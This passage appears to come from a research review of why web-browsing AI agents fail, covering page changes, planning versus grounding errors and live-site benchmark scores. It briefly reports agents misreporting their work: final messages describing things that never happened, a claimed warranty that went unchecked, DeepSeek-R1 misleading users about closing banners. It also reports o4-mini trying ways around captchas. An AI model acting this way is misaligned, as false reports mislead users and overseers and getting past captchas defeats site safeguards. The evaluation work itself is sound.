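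| Agent | Tasks completed, unchanged | Attributes shuffled | Random delays | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver | 29.1% | 24.7% | 25.3% | 26.5% |
| SkillRL | 31.6% | 27.6% | 28.0% | 28.9% |
| SCAFFOLD | 42.7% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

SkillWeaver's skills can contain exact selectors, such as `#code` for the discount field. SCAFFOLD instead stores a description, such as "the discount code field", and a small vision-language model finds the matching element on the current page. SCAFFOLD also checks whether a skill had the expected result and retries once if it did not, so descriptions may explain only part of its smaller loss.

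Shuffling the attributes lowered the two older agents' scores by about four points, close to the average loss from noisy markup in StressWeb. But SkillWeaver also lost 2.6 points when the researchers simply reran the same tasks a week later on sites they host themselves. The shuffling may therefore account for less than half of its 4.4-point loss.

### Old and new versions of the same site

A redesign changes much more than attributes. In the TimeWarp benchmark, described earlier, versions 1 to 5 of each site run from the early web to modern designs, and version 6 is mostly a clean, minimal design. People completed 97.1% of the test goals in every version. Qwen3-VL-8B's success rates, in percent, depended on what it read:

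| Observation | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 | 7.4 |
| Accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 8.1 |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 |

The test had 103 goals per version, so chance could explain much of the seven- or eight-point spread for text, but it could not easily explain the spread for marked screenshots. Ishmam and Marino suggest that redesigns change a page's appearance more than its HTML or accessibility tree. Agents given either kind of text did worst on version 5, which has complex markup and pop-up advertisements in its shop.

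Training on one design made agents much more fragile. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, which read the accessibility tree, on recordings of successful runs:

| Versions used in training | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| v1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| v5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| v1 to v5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

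Training on version 1 alone barely helped on version 1 and halved the success rate on version 5. Training on five versions raised the score on version 6, which the model had never seen, from 23.0% to 29.7%. The five versions also supplied about five times as many recordings, and more data helped by itself, so the variety of page versions may not explain the whole gain.

People refined a written plan for each goal using only one version of the site, and a stronger agent then carried out the plan on all versions to make the recordings. Developers could use the same method to retrain an agent after a redesign without recording every task again by hand.

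Agents can also fail when only a page's colours or text change. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, such as a calendar and a messenger, and ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on 15 short tasks. They varied the apps' theme, font, language and descriptions, but not how the apps worked. Across these versions, the average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 4% to 63%. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75%.

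GPT-4o was also more likely to name elements that were not on the page when the apps contained misleading text, such as a banner stating that the task was already complete. Real websites that differ in structure usually differ in wording and colour too, and these results suggest that such differences can matter as much as the markup.

### Different results on an unchanged page

As the reruns described earlier showed, results also vary when nobody has changed the page. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* measured this by running a plain agent three times on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks:

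| Model | Average success rate | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8% | 54.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.0% | 54.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.5% | 46.5% | 27.8% |

Between 12% and 19% of the tasks had mixed results. The researchers attribute this to small differences in how the servers compute the model's output, and to slow page loads, timeouts and server errors. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also considers ambiguous instructions, which an agent may interpret differently each time, and changes in the agent's plan.

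Most tasks were much more predictable than the average success rate implies. If Gemini had a 47.8% chance of success on every task in every run, it would solve about 11% of tasks all three times (0.478³) and 86% at least once (1 − 0.522³). It actually solved 42% all three times and 54% at least once, so it almost always succeeded on some tasks and almost always failed on others. A feature of the page could explain why a task fails every time, but if a task fails only sometimes, the feature could make a mistake more likely without fully explaining it by itself.

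An agent's total score varies less between runs than its results on single tasks, both in the repeated runs by Guan and colleagues and on live websites. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), which tests agents on personalised tasks, the standard deviation of the total score across three runs was at most 1.4 points. Researchers would need to run a task several times on both versions of a page to find out whether the change caused a failure on that task.

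## Do failures come from misreading the page or from poor planning?

An agent can click the wrong button because it misread the page or because it chose the wrong step. On the order form, an agent that goes straight to the delivery speed without entering the discount code has made a planning error. An agent that means to apply the delivery speed but clicks the discount "Apply" button has made a grounding error. The difference matters to developers because giving an agent a clearer view of the page may not help much if its plan is wrong. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about which type of error causes more failed tasks.

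### The case that grounding is the bottleneck

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduced SeeAct, an agent that chooses an action and finds the element to act on in separate stages. First, GPT-4V uses a screenshot to describe the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. A later stage works out which HTML element the description refers to. The researchers tried three versions of that stage. They also had people pick the element the model's description meant, which they called oracle grounding, to estimate how well the agent would do if it always found the element it had described.

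These are the percentages of recorded Mind2Web steps that each version got entirely right, on 30 tasks from each test set:

| How the agent found the element | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program searched the DOM for the text and type that GPT-4V gave | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4V chose a labelled box on the screenshot | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4V chose from a list of HTML candidates | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
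| A person chose | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

People beat the best automatic version by 20 to 32 points. The researchers also examined 100 steps in which GPT-4V described the right action but chose the wrong box. In 54 of them, the target had no box and the model made up a label for it.

In Zheng and colleagues' test on 90 live-website tasks, SeeAct completed 34 (37.8%) when it chose page elements from a candidate list and 46 (51.1%) when a person did the grounding, finding the element for each action. Perfect grounding reduced the number of failed tasks from 56 to 44, or by about a fifth, so most failures in this test had other causes.

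### The case that planning is the bottleneck

Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *From Grounding to Planning*, argued that grounding was nearly solved. They ran two tests of GPT-4o on recorded Mind2Web steps. In the grounding test, the instruction named the action and the element, as in "Click on Jobs", and the agent only had to find that element. The best version of the agent found the right element in 703 of 777 steps (90.4%).

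The planning test used the same 703 steps but gave the agent only the overall task, such as ordering a flight, and its past actions. The agent's element accuracy fell to 47.4%. Prune4Web's accuracy fell similarly when it had to write its own sub-tasks.

The researchers then shortened the list of elements, always keeping the correct one on it:

| Elements to choose from | Element accuracy |
|---|---|
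| 2 | 86.1% |
| 5 | 75.3% |
| 10 | 70.4% |
| 20 | 63.7% |
| 50 | 57.8% |
| All | 47.4% |

When an agent has only two elements to choose from and still picks the wrong one 14% of the time, it is hard to blame a crowded page. Shlomov and colleagues concluded that models of this type could not act as web agents even with perfect grounding. Shortening the list of candidate elements helped much less with a realistic ranking program, which sometimes drops the correct element. With that program, accuracy peaked at 49.1% with 30 candidates.

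A rough calculation suggests that the table contains both problems. Suppose that the agent either knows the right element, in a share *k* of steps, or guesses at random among *n* elements. Then

*accuracy = k + (1 − k) / n*

With two elements, an accuracy of 86.1% implies that the agent knows what to do in about 72% of steps (*k* ≈ 72%). In the other 28%, it does not know what to do even with the shortest possible list, which looks like poor planning. But *k* falls to 67% with ten elements, 57% with fifty and about 47% with the whole page. The task is the same in each case, so the further drop must come from the added elements. Some of them may be reasonable alternatives that Mind2Web marks as wrong because it records only one route through each task.

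### What the grounding test left out

The 90.4% depends heavily on which steps Shlomov and colleagues kept. They started with 8,628 and discarded 823 because their software had not extracted the correct element from the page. From a later sample of 995 steps, they removed 218 in which another element looked identical to the correct one, as when a button and a link both read "Jobs".

The test excluded missing elements and look-alike controls, two of the main ways that a page's structure misleads an agent, so it left out many of the hardest cases for grounding. Accuracy would have been about 82% if the agent had guessed correctly on half of the 218 duplicates, and 71% if it had failed on all of them. Both figures are still far above 47%. Many duplicates also lead to the same place, so a wrong guess between them does no harm.

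Because the instruction also contained the element's own label, the experiment shows that GPT-4o could usually find a control when told its name. An agent working alone has to read the page well enough to learn that the control exists.

### Scoring each stage of the same agent

Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, measured where SeeAct loses the correct element. They ran a modified version with six models on 490 recorded steps from 90 Mind2Web tasks. The software splits the page into four sections. For each section, the model lists relevant elements, describes an action or declines to act, and matches the action to an HTML element. A final call chooses among the actions proposed for the different sections. This table gives the percentage of steps in which the correct element survived each stage:

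| Stage | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed as relevant | 74.4 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| Chosen for the next action | 70.2 | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| Matched to the HTML | 62.9 | 49.3 | 52.9 |
| Selected from all sections | 54.3 | 36.5 | 38.6 |

GPT-4o lost about 30 points before the matching stage, seven during it, and nearly nine in the final selection. Röder and colleagues conclude that planning and the final selection are the main bottlenecks.

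Another of their results complicates that conclusion. When they added a text list of the candidate elements to the screenshot, all six models chose the right next action 9 to 18 percentage points more often. GPT-4o went from 70.2% to 79.7%. The tasks had not changed, so some of the "planning" errors were probably failures to notice an element in the screenshot. But part of the gain may have come from the list narrowing the options, and this version also split the page into five sections.

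With the list, GPT-4o's final result fell from 54.3% to 51.0%. The models proposed an action in nearly every section when they had a list to choose from, even where none was needed, so the final call had more proposals to sort through. The final call's accuracy averaged 73% with two proposals and 56% with four.

The researchers also sorted one set of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors by hand:

| Cause | Share of errors |
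|---|---|
| Reasonable action that differed from the recording | 39.2% |
| Filters applied in a different order | 11.4% |
| Faulty reasoning | 21.5% |
| Confusion between similar elements | 20.3% |
| Suspected fault in the recorded task | 7.6% |

Half of the apparent errors were acceptable actions. The percentages match fractions of 79, which would mean 17 reasoning errors and 16 confusions between similar elements. In this small sample, real failures therefore split almost evenly between planning and grounding. The similar elements included several buttons labeled "booking" that looked identical in the shortened HTML. Shlomov and colleagues had removed cases like these.

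### Correct choices that fail in execution

An agent can plan well and find the right element but still fail to act on it. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) compared two agents built on GPT-4o mini on WebArena's 812 tasks. One chose each step after seeing the current page. The other wrote a complete plan from the first page and kept it in its prompt throughout.

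They use "element accuracy" in a different sense, to mean how often the action the software performed matched the one the agent announced in its reasoning. It was 82% for the step-by-step agent and 90% for the planning agent.

Some of these failures came from the format of the command. In one, the model wrote `scroll [direction=down]` when the software accepted only `scroll [down]`. In other failures, a valid command had no effect, and the researchers could not see why. Retrying sometimes worked. When it didn't, the agent could repeat the action until the software ended the run.

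The measure does not show whether the agent chose the right element. The planning agent scored higher on it than the step-by-step agent but completed fewer tasks (36.3% versus 38.4%) and matched fewer of the steps in a human recording (58% versus 82%).

Failed actions can be a poor guide to failed tasks. *WebXSkill* (2026) reports on a WebArena agent that reuses saved sequences of actions. These sequences ran without error 96% of the time on the shop but only 52% of the time on the shop's admin pages, which have the most complex structure in WebArena. The most common fault on the admin pages was a final click, meant to close a menu, that landed on something that could not respond. The earlier steps had worked, and 80% of the affected tasks still succeeded, so the gap is not strong evidence that structure causes tasks to fail.

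When the researchers inspected the failed runs by hand, they found that the most common problem was a wrong final answer after a correct sequence of actions. An agent that reaches the right page and reports the wrong figure may have misread the page, but a test that checks only clicks would not detect that.

### Where failed runs leave the right path

Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten websites that log the meaning of each action, such as "opened this product" or "applied this filter". Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks, and only one item on the site satisfies each instruction. The log shows whether the last item an agent opened before its final action was the right one. The researchers could then calculate how often the agent finished the task after finding that item:

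| Agent | Found the right item | Finished after finding it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.3% | 86.7% | 58.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% |

Failing to find the right item accounts for roughly 60% of failures for the two strongest agents and at least 80% for the others. Claude received a list of page elements as well as screenshots, while the other agents received only screenshots, so the table does not compare the models on equal inputs.

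The researchers located the decisive mistake by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task and finding the last state both runs shared. After that point, some failed runs took a wrong turn, while others finished too early or carried on after they should have finished. The most common wrong turn for every agent was opening the wrong item. Agents that finished too early had usually skipped opening an item's page or looking elsewhere on the site.

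In one such run, UI-TARS had to buy a dress with a two-year warranty. It opened the first plausible dress and added it to the cart without scrolling down to the specifications. Its reasoning included the claim that the dress had the warranty.

WebStep also plants distractors, which match the target on every detail shown in a list of results but differ on a detail that appears only on the item's own page. The percentage of tasks in which each agent found the right item fell as the number of distractors rose:

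| Agent | One distractor | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 90.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6 | 87.9 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 78.2 | 65.2 | 51.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 53.8 | 45.6 | 37.3 |
| Fara-7B | 64.1 | 41.9 | 32.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.6 | 34.5 | 32.3 |

The three columns cover different tasks, so other differences in difficulty may explain part of the decline. An agent cannot avoid these distractors by reading the list more carefully, because the list does not contain the deciding detail. It has to open the items and compare them, which requires planning.

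### How definitions change the answer

The studies draw the line between planning and grounding in different places:

| Study | What the agent received | What it still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | The task, and a person to find each element it described | Choose each action |
| Shlomov and colleagues, grounding test | The name of the next element | Find that element |
| Aghzal and colleagues | A correct plan of about three subgoals | Choose and perform about seven actions |

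Aghzal and colleagues used 104 tasks on live websites, with correct plans based on expert annotations, and concluded that carrying out the plan was the main bottleneck. When gpt-5-nano wrote its own plans in ordinary language, it left out only 4.2% of the steps in the correct plans, but 29.4% of the steps it wrote matched nothing in them.

This seems to contradict Shlomov and colleagues because the two teams classify some of the same work differently. If the subgoal is to filter a list by price, for example, Aghzal and colleagues count working out which menu to open as part of execution, while Shlomov and colleagues count it as planning because their grounding test supplies the name of the menu.

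A grounding error can also look like a planning error. In one WebStep task, Fara had to filter code repositories by the language TypeScript and star the one with the most forks. It meant to use the language filter but clicked the word "TypeScript" in a repository's entry, so it sorted an unfiltered list and starred the wrong repository. Chung and colleagues count this as a failure to find the right item, although Fara's plan was sound and its mistake was a wrong-instance error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) counts following the wrong navigation branch and ignoring constraints as planning errors, so a judge who looked only at the outcome could easily classify Fara's mistake as a planning error.

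In one case, a planning error by Shahnovsky and Dror's agent probably came from missing page information. The task asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The person who recorded the task selected "Foot" on the directions form, but the agent's plan omitted that step. The model had probably written the plan before the form opened.

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), a study of phone apps, has stricter rules for labelling failures. A failure counts as a grounding error only if the plan was right and the agent could not find or operate the correct element. Other labels cover failures where planning and grounding both contributed, faults in the agent's software, and faults in the app or the test. Under these rules, Fara's click would be a grounding error and the badly formatted scroll command would be a software fault. A judge must still infer what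 the agent intended.

### Separating the two causes

The most direct test would vary the page and the plan independently. On the order form, researchers could run the same agent under four conditions:

| | Agent plans for itself | Agent receives each correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Original page | Normal run | Tests reading alone |
| Buttons renamed "Apply discount" and "Apply delivery speed" | Tests planning on a clear page | Should nearly always succeed |

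If renaming the buttons fixed a run that had seemed badly planned, the page would have been at least part of the cause. Researchers would also need to keep pages with duplicate or missing elements, count any route to the correct result as a success, and record both the element the agent intended and the action the browser performed.

Shlomov and colleagues came close to this design, because they tried two ways of extracting elements from the page in both of their tests. These are GPT-4o's scores with screenshots:

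| How the software read the page | Task only | Element named |
|---|---|---|
| Simple script | 32.9% | 78.4% |
| Richer rules that add nearby labels | 47.4% | 90.4% |

Naming the element raised accuracy by 43 to 46 points. Reading the page better raised it by 12 to 15 points, and helped at least as much when the agent had to plan for itself. The comparison favours the richer rules for reading the page, because the "task only" column includes only steps that the agent had already grounded correctly with those rules. The two versions also ranked elements differently. Even so, the results suggest that the way software reads a page affects an agent's plans as well as its clicks.

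No one seems to have repeated these tests with the strongest models of 2026. The closest evidence suggests that such models rarely fail because they cannot find a control they have correctly identified. In WebStep, once Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had found the right item, they finished the task more than 90% of the time, and most of their failures came before that point. But WebStep's sites have no late-loading content or third-party frames, so they leave out many of the structures that make controls hard to reach.

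Newer models also choose the wrong item. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use first-person images to act on websites, and it sorts 604 failed runs by cause. In one of its three settings, 90.2% of failures came from not matching the user's description to a suitable item on the site. The researchers call this "context grounding", but the agent's problem is deciding which product the user means, and it may have no trouble clicking on the one it chooses. In the live setting, two of the four models failed most often because they settled on an item too soon or kept pursuing the old target after the user had changed the request. These errors accounted for 45.7% of their failures.

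## How often do agents fail on complex real websites?

The best agents now complete nearly all short tasks on real websites, but the same models fail most long ones. By April 2026, several developers had reported success rates of 90% or more on Online-Mind2Web, the best-known test of agents on live public websites. One of those models, GPT-5.4, completed 33.5% of tasks on a test with longer tasks and 6.5% on a test that involves purchases, appointments and job applications.

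### Scores on Online-Mind2Web

The Online-Mind2Web test has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. According to the *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, a page from the test's creators at Ohio State University's OSU NLP Group, a task is easy if a person needed one to five steps, medium if six to ten, and hard if more. One easy task is to open the reviews of a beef sirloin recipe. A hard one is to find the cheapest package of hotel, flight and car from New York to San Francisco for two adults and a child, with free breakfast and a spa.

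People judge some runs, and a language model called WebJudge judges others. WebJudge reads the task's key requirements, selected screenshots and the list of the agent's actions, then decides whether the agent completed the task. When it runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, it agrees with people 85.7% of the time. Developers have to leave the agent's final message out of the record because it may describe things that never happened.

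| Agent | Success rate | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct with GPT-4o | 30.7% | People |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | People |
| Navigator, from the company Yutori | 78.7% | People |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | OpenAI did not publish its judge |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | The company's own AI judge |

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test and found that many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, the 2024 agent described in the previous section. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported the 92.8% figure for an agent that saw only screenshots. Because the agent never read the HTML or the accessibility tree, long or deeply nested markup can hardly have caused its errors, but pop-ups, small targets and look-alike buttons could have.

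Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* describes how the company Browser Use reached 97% by having Claude Code repeatedly test and revise its agent. The biggest improvement came from letting the agent write Python code that extracts data from the HTML, in addition to clicking and typing. Part of the score may therefore come from tasks where the agent read the answer from the HTML and hardly needed to operate the page.

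No one seems to have published an Online-Mind2Web success rate for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only speed on "the Mind2Web benchmark", at 1.9 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Browser Use tested Claude Fable 5 on its own set of 100 live-web tasks, which include frames, forms and pop-up menus. The model passed 80, gave wrong results on 16, and reached the 30-minute limit on the other four.

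The most recent human-checked results come from WebRetriever, a test with 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites. In its hardest track, the agent starts from a given address and must operate the site to return an answer that the judges can check exactly. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 47%, and an agent with Kimi K3 came second with 28%.

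### Why does the same agent get such different scores?

Several agents have results on more than one live-site test. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) has 200 long tasks, based partly on volunteers' browsing histories. Steel.dev's *ClawBench* describes a test with 153 everyday tasks that change something on a site, such as making a purchase or applying for a job. Software blocks the final submission so that agents do not place real orders. The table also draws on Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a list of published scores.

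| Agent | Online-Mind2Web | Other live-site tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | Odysseys 33.5%, ClawBench 6.5% |
| Google's computer-use agent with Gemini 2.5 | 69.0% | WebRetriever 21% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4o | 30.7% | WebRetriever 6% |
| Browser Use with GPT-4o | 30.0% | WebRetriever 11% |
| Agent-E with GPT-4o | 28.0% | WebRetriever 9% |

Results on business software and copied sites fall in between. The best agents completed about half of the Salesforce tasks and about three-quarters of the ServiceNow tasks described earlier, and passed just over half of the checkpoints on StressWeb's unaltered sites.

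Task length explains much of the difference. On Odysseys, Claude Opus 4.6 met every requirement in 97.8% of easy tasks, 71.7% of medium ones and 11.0% of hard ones. One hard task is to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, with a real game at each. Two kinds of failure had little to do with how pages are built. Opus often kept gathering information and never wrote the document the user had asked for. It reached the 100-step limit on 39% of tasks, and it completed many more when Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps. GPT-5.4 scored zero on seven tasks, and on four of them it wrote a detailed plan and then stopped after a few steps.

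The choice of judge can move a score by more than ten points. Steel.dev lists four agents that both people and WebJudge scored, with figures that come from Yutori:

| Agent | People | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

People rated Claude 4.0 above Claude 4.5, and WebJudge reversed the order. Three of the four gaps are much wider than the 3.8 points that OSU NLP Group reports for WebJudge. A small gap can also hide many mistakes. *StructAgent* (2026) compared a similar judge with people on 150 runs and found 21 disagreements. The judge failed 14 runs that people had passed and passed seven that people had failed. These errors partly cancelled out, leaving a gap of only 4.7 points (7 of 150).

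Long runs are especially hard to judge. On 120 Opus runs, a judge that gave one verdict for the whole run agreed with people 75.2% of the time, while a judge that checked each requirement separately agreed 92.6% of the time. With the single verdict, Opus's score on Odysseys would have been 37.0% instead of 44.5%, and GPT-5.4's 21.5% instead of 33.5%. According to Müller, judges that rely on screenshots also tend to treat data that an agent extracted with code as invented, which is why Browser Use built its own judge.

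Researchers differ in how they handle sites that block automated visitors. *CAP*, a test covered below, started with 139 candidate sites and removed 31 that blocked agents or required a login. Han could not reach the sites for 16 of WebRetriever's 100 public tasks from the network used for testing. If an agent solved 55 of the 100 tasks, its success rate would be 55% with those 16 counted as failures and 65% with them excluded. Müller reports that many companies drop tasks they consider impossible before publishing a score, although Browser Use kept all 300.

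Tests also differ in whether an agent may bypass a page's controls. An early version of Han's agent could open any address directly, and did so 692 times in 70 tasks. It often went to a search engine or a site's data interface, and 58% of its correct answers came from such shortcuts. The WebRetriever Challenge, a contest with the same kind of task, forbids them. In Odysseys, by contrast, GPT-5.4 opened a page's raw source code in 23 runs when the page failed to display properly, and read details such as stock levels from it. Such a success shows that the agent found the information, but not that it could use the site's controls.

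The age of the models also affects the scores. The top score on Princeton University's independent *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard is 42.3%, but the newest model listed is GPT-5, from August 2025, and the team has paused updates.

### A stricter test with complex controls

*CAP* combines several of these reasons for low scores. It has 420 tasks on 108 live sites, and the researchers evaluated agents on 198 of the tasks. A typical task spans three sites and requires about seven complex actions, such as dragging a map, and four visual steps, such as reading a value off a chart. In one long task, the agent has to choose five science-fiction films on IMDb, study their reviews on Letterboxd, look for related novels on Goodreads, find papers on AI ethics, and finally find two analysis videos on YouTube.

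The scoring works in three steps:

1. A language model writes a checklist for the task, including the complex actions it requires.
2. A judge based on GPT-4o reads the agent's final answer, opens the pages the answer cites, and marks each item as passed or failed.
3. A program combines the marks. If an item marked as critical fails, the whole branch of the checklist above it scores zero.

Full success means passing every item. Partial completion is the average of the combined scores. These are some of the results, mostly for systems from late 2025:

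| System | Full success | Partial completion |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 8% | 23% |
| Fellou | 7% | 24% |
| Comet | 6% | 48% |
| browser-use with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 21% |
| browser-use with GPT-5 | 2% | 15% |
| People | 10% | 35% |

The human participants were computer science graduate students who had an hour for each task. They could perform the individual steps, but they usually failed because they overlooked one requirement in a long task. Partial completion is therefore the fairer measure, and Comet did better than people on it. But Comet wrote about 104,000 tokens per task, compared with 3,000 to 8,000 for the other commercial agents, so it may have met more requirements by reporting more.

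The judge was slightly lenient. The researchers had a person grade 100 answers, and the judge gave the same grade on 96. It passed the other four, which the person had failed, so it passed 17 answers and the person passed 13.

The researchers also scored each type of step from 0 to 1. Choosing a date range scored 0.110, and working with the nodes of a tree, such as nested folders, scored 0.087. Telling whether a section of the page was expanded or collapsed scored 0.092, and reading an exact value from a chart scored 0.000. Expanded sections show how page structure can cause errors, because an agent that mistakes an open section for a closed one may click its heading and hide the text it needs. An accessibility tree can record the state in words, while a screenshot may show it only as a small arrow.

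The score of 0.110 may understate how often agents can set a date range, because the judge infers from the final answer whether a step took place. An agent that chose the right dates but cited no source for the result may get no credit. People scored only 35% on complex actions overall, even though they can use a date picker. On *ComponentBench*, which checks the control itself, agents completed between 59% and 83% of date and time tasks, depending on how they read the page.

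The researchers concluded that the kind of complex step in a task matters more than the number of such steps. They counted the steps each task required and found high and low scores across the whole range of step counts. A single difficult step can spoil a task because the result from one site often determines what to look for on the next. However, the evidence is a plot of the tasks, and scores were low overall, so longer tasks had little room to do worse.

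Among individual sites, the lowest scores were on the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (0.033) and on Google Flights (0.048). The researchers attribute this to information that appears only after filtering, dragging or hovering. But Wikipedia, which is mostly plain text, was also among the ten lowest-scoring sites, at 0.131, so complicated controls cannot be the whole explanation. The difficulty of the tasks probably matters too.

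### Captchas, pop-up banners and moments when people step in

*BrowserArena* looks for recurring failures in tasks that users submit. Two agents attempt each task on the open web, and people give feedback on individual steps. The agents repeatedly had trouble with captchas (puzzles meant to keep programs out), closing pop-up banners, and going directly to a web address.

OpenAI's o4-mini tried a wider range of ways around captchas than the other models, while DeepSeek-R1 consistently misled users about whether it had closed a banner.

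Only the banners are clearly a matter of page structure, because they are overlays. A captcha is a deliberate barrier, and an agent that goes straight to an address skips the page's links. In the tests by Aghzal and colleagues described earlier, a quarter to a third of the addresses that small models opened this way did not exist.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) examines when people take over from an agent. Twenty participants each did ten set tasks and ten of their own with an agent that reads a screenshot and the accessibility tree. On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6. On the participants' own tasks, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9.

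People stepped in for three main reasons:

- **The agent made a mistake or got stuck.** It chose the wrong element, acted too early or repeated an action that did nothing. One agent picked a location from a drop-down menu before it had finished searching for the product.
- **The agent's choice did not match what the person wanted.** Sometimes it had ignored a price limit, and sometimes the person had not thought to mention a preferred brand of toothpaste.
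- **The site was too difficult for the agent.** Participants described trouble with dropdowns, captchas, changing layouts and complex DOM elements, as well as pages that did not load fully.

The first and third reasons include many of the errors that page structure can cause. Some participants took control only to prevent a mistake they could not undo, so the share of steps that people took is not a failure rate.

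### How many of the failures come from the page?

Han, whose agent came second in the WebRetriever Challenge, gives the most detailed breakdown. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, took only screenshots as input and clicked at coordinates. Han submitted four versions between 29 August and 2 September 2026, changing only the software around the model, and the score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100.

Some early failures came from how pages work. When an agent clicks a standard drop-down menu, the browser draws the open list outside the page, so the list never appears in the screenshot. In one task, the agent clicked the same menu nine times and gave up. Han added an action that finds the menu at those coordinates and sets the option directly. If the option does not exist, the software returns the valid options.

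Some charts embedded in frames did not respond to ordinary clicks. In other cases the click worked, but the software monitored only the main page and reported to the model that nothing had changed, so the model abandoned a correct action. The revised software also monitors the frame, and if a click has no effect, it resends the click through the frame's DOM. On a dashboard of political data, this let the agent select Bolivia and find a value it had never reached in earlier runs.

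Other failures looked like misread pages but were unrelated to page structure. The service that ran the model shrank each screenshot before the model saw it, and the software did not correct for this. Every click therefore landed at three-quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges. A version that fixed this and some smaller problems solved 20 of 24 tasks instead of eight. The model also typed stray formatting codes into search boxes in 4.9% of runs.

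The last submission added the frame handling and scored 57, up from 46. It also doubled the step limit to 80 and retried failed model calls, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the frame handling. In a separate test, raising the step limit alone increased the number of solved tasks from at most one of eight to four.

Han then sorted the 100 public tasks by the best result from any run. Some tasks fit more than one group, and several counts are approximate:

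| Best result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 55 |
| Site could not be reached | 16 |
| Official answer was out of date or used a different definition | 13 |
| Captcha, canvas-only page, or an answer that needed a typed address or several pages | 6 |
| Frame, chart or other control that the agent could not operate | about 4 |
| Wrong decision, or no route to the answer | 3 |

Of the 100 tasks, 29 involved unreachable sites or faulty answers. Among the rest, at most ten persistent failures involved a page element the agent could not operate, compared with three that involved a poor decision. The sample is small, and the count leaves out errors that the agent avoided in at least one run. The results cover one screenshot agent whose developer had already spent weeks removing this kind of fault, so an agent without those fixes would probably fail more tasks because of frames and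 menus.

The software around a model also made a large difference in Princeton's results. GPT-5 completed 42.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in SeeAct and 32.0% in other agent software. At high reasoning effort, o4-mini completed 32.0% and 20.0%, respectively.

Agents can also fail because they do not know how a site works. In *WebRetriever* (2026), agents completed an average of 21.1% of basic navigation tasks, and 29.2% when given instructions for using each site. The pages did not change, so the instructions probably helped agents plan a route.

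High scores on the usual tests are weak evidence that an agent can use the hardest controls, because those tests rarely include them. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam et al., 2026) used a model to label the interactions needed in 15,700 tasks from four earlier benchmarks, and only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging. On 65 websites built for the paper with a wider mix of controls, ten small open models succeeded at an average of 12.4% of dragging and gesture steps, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest group of interactions.

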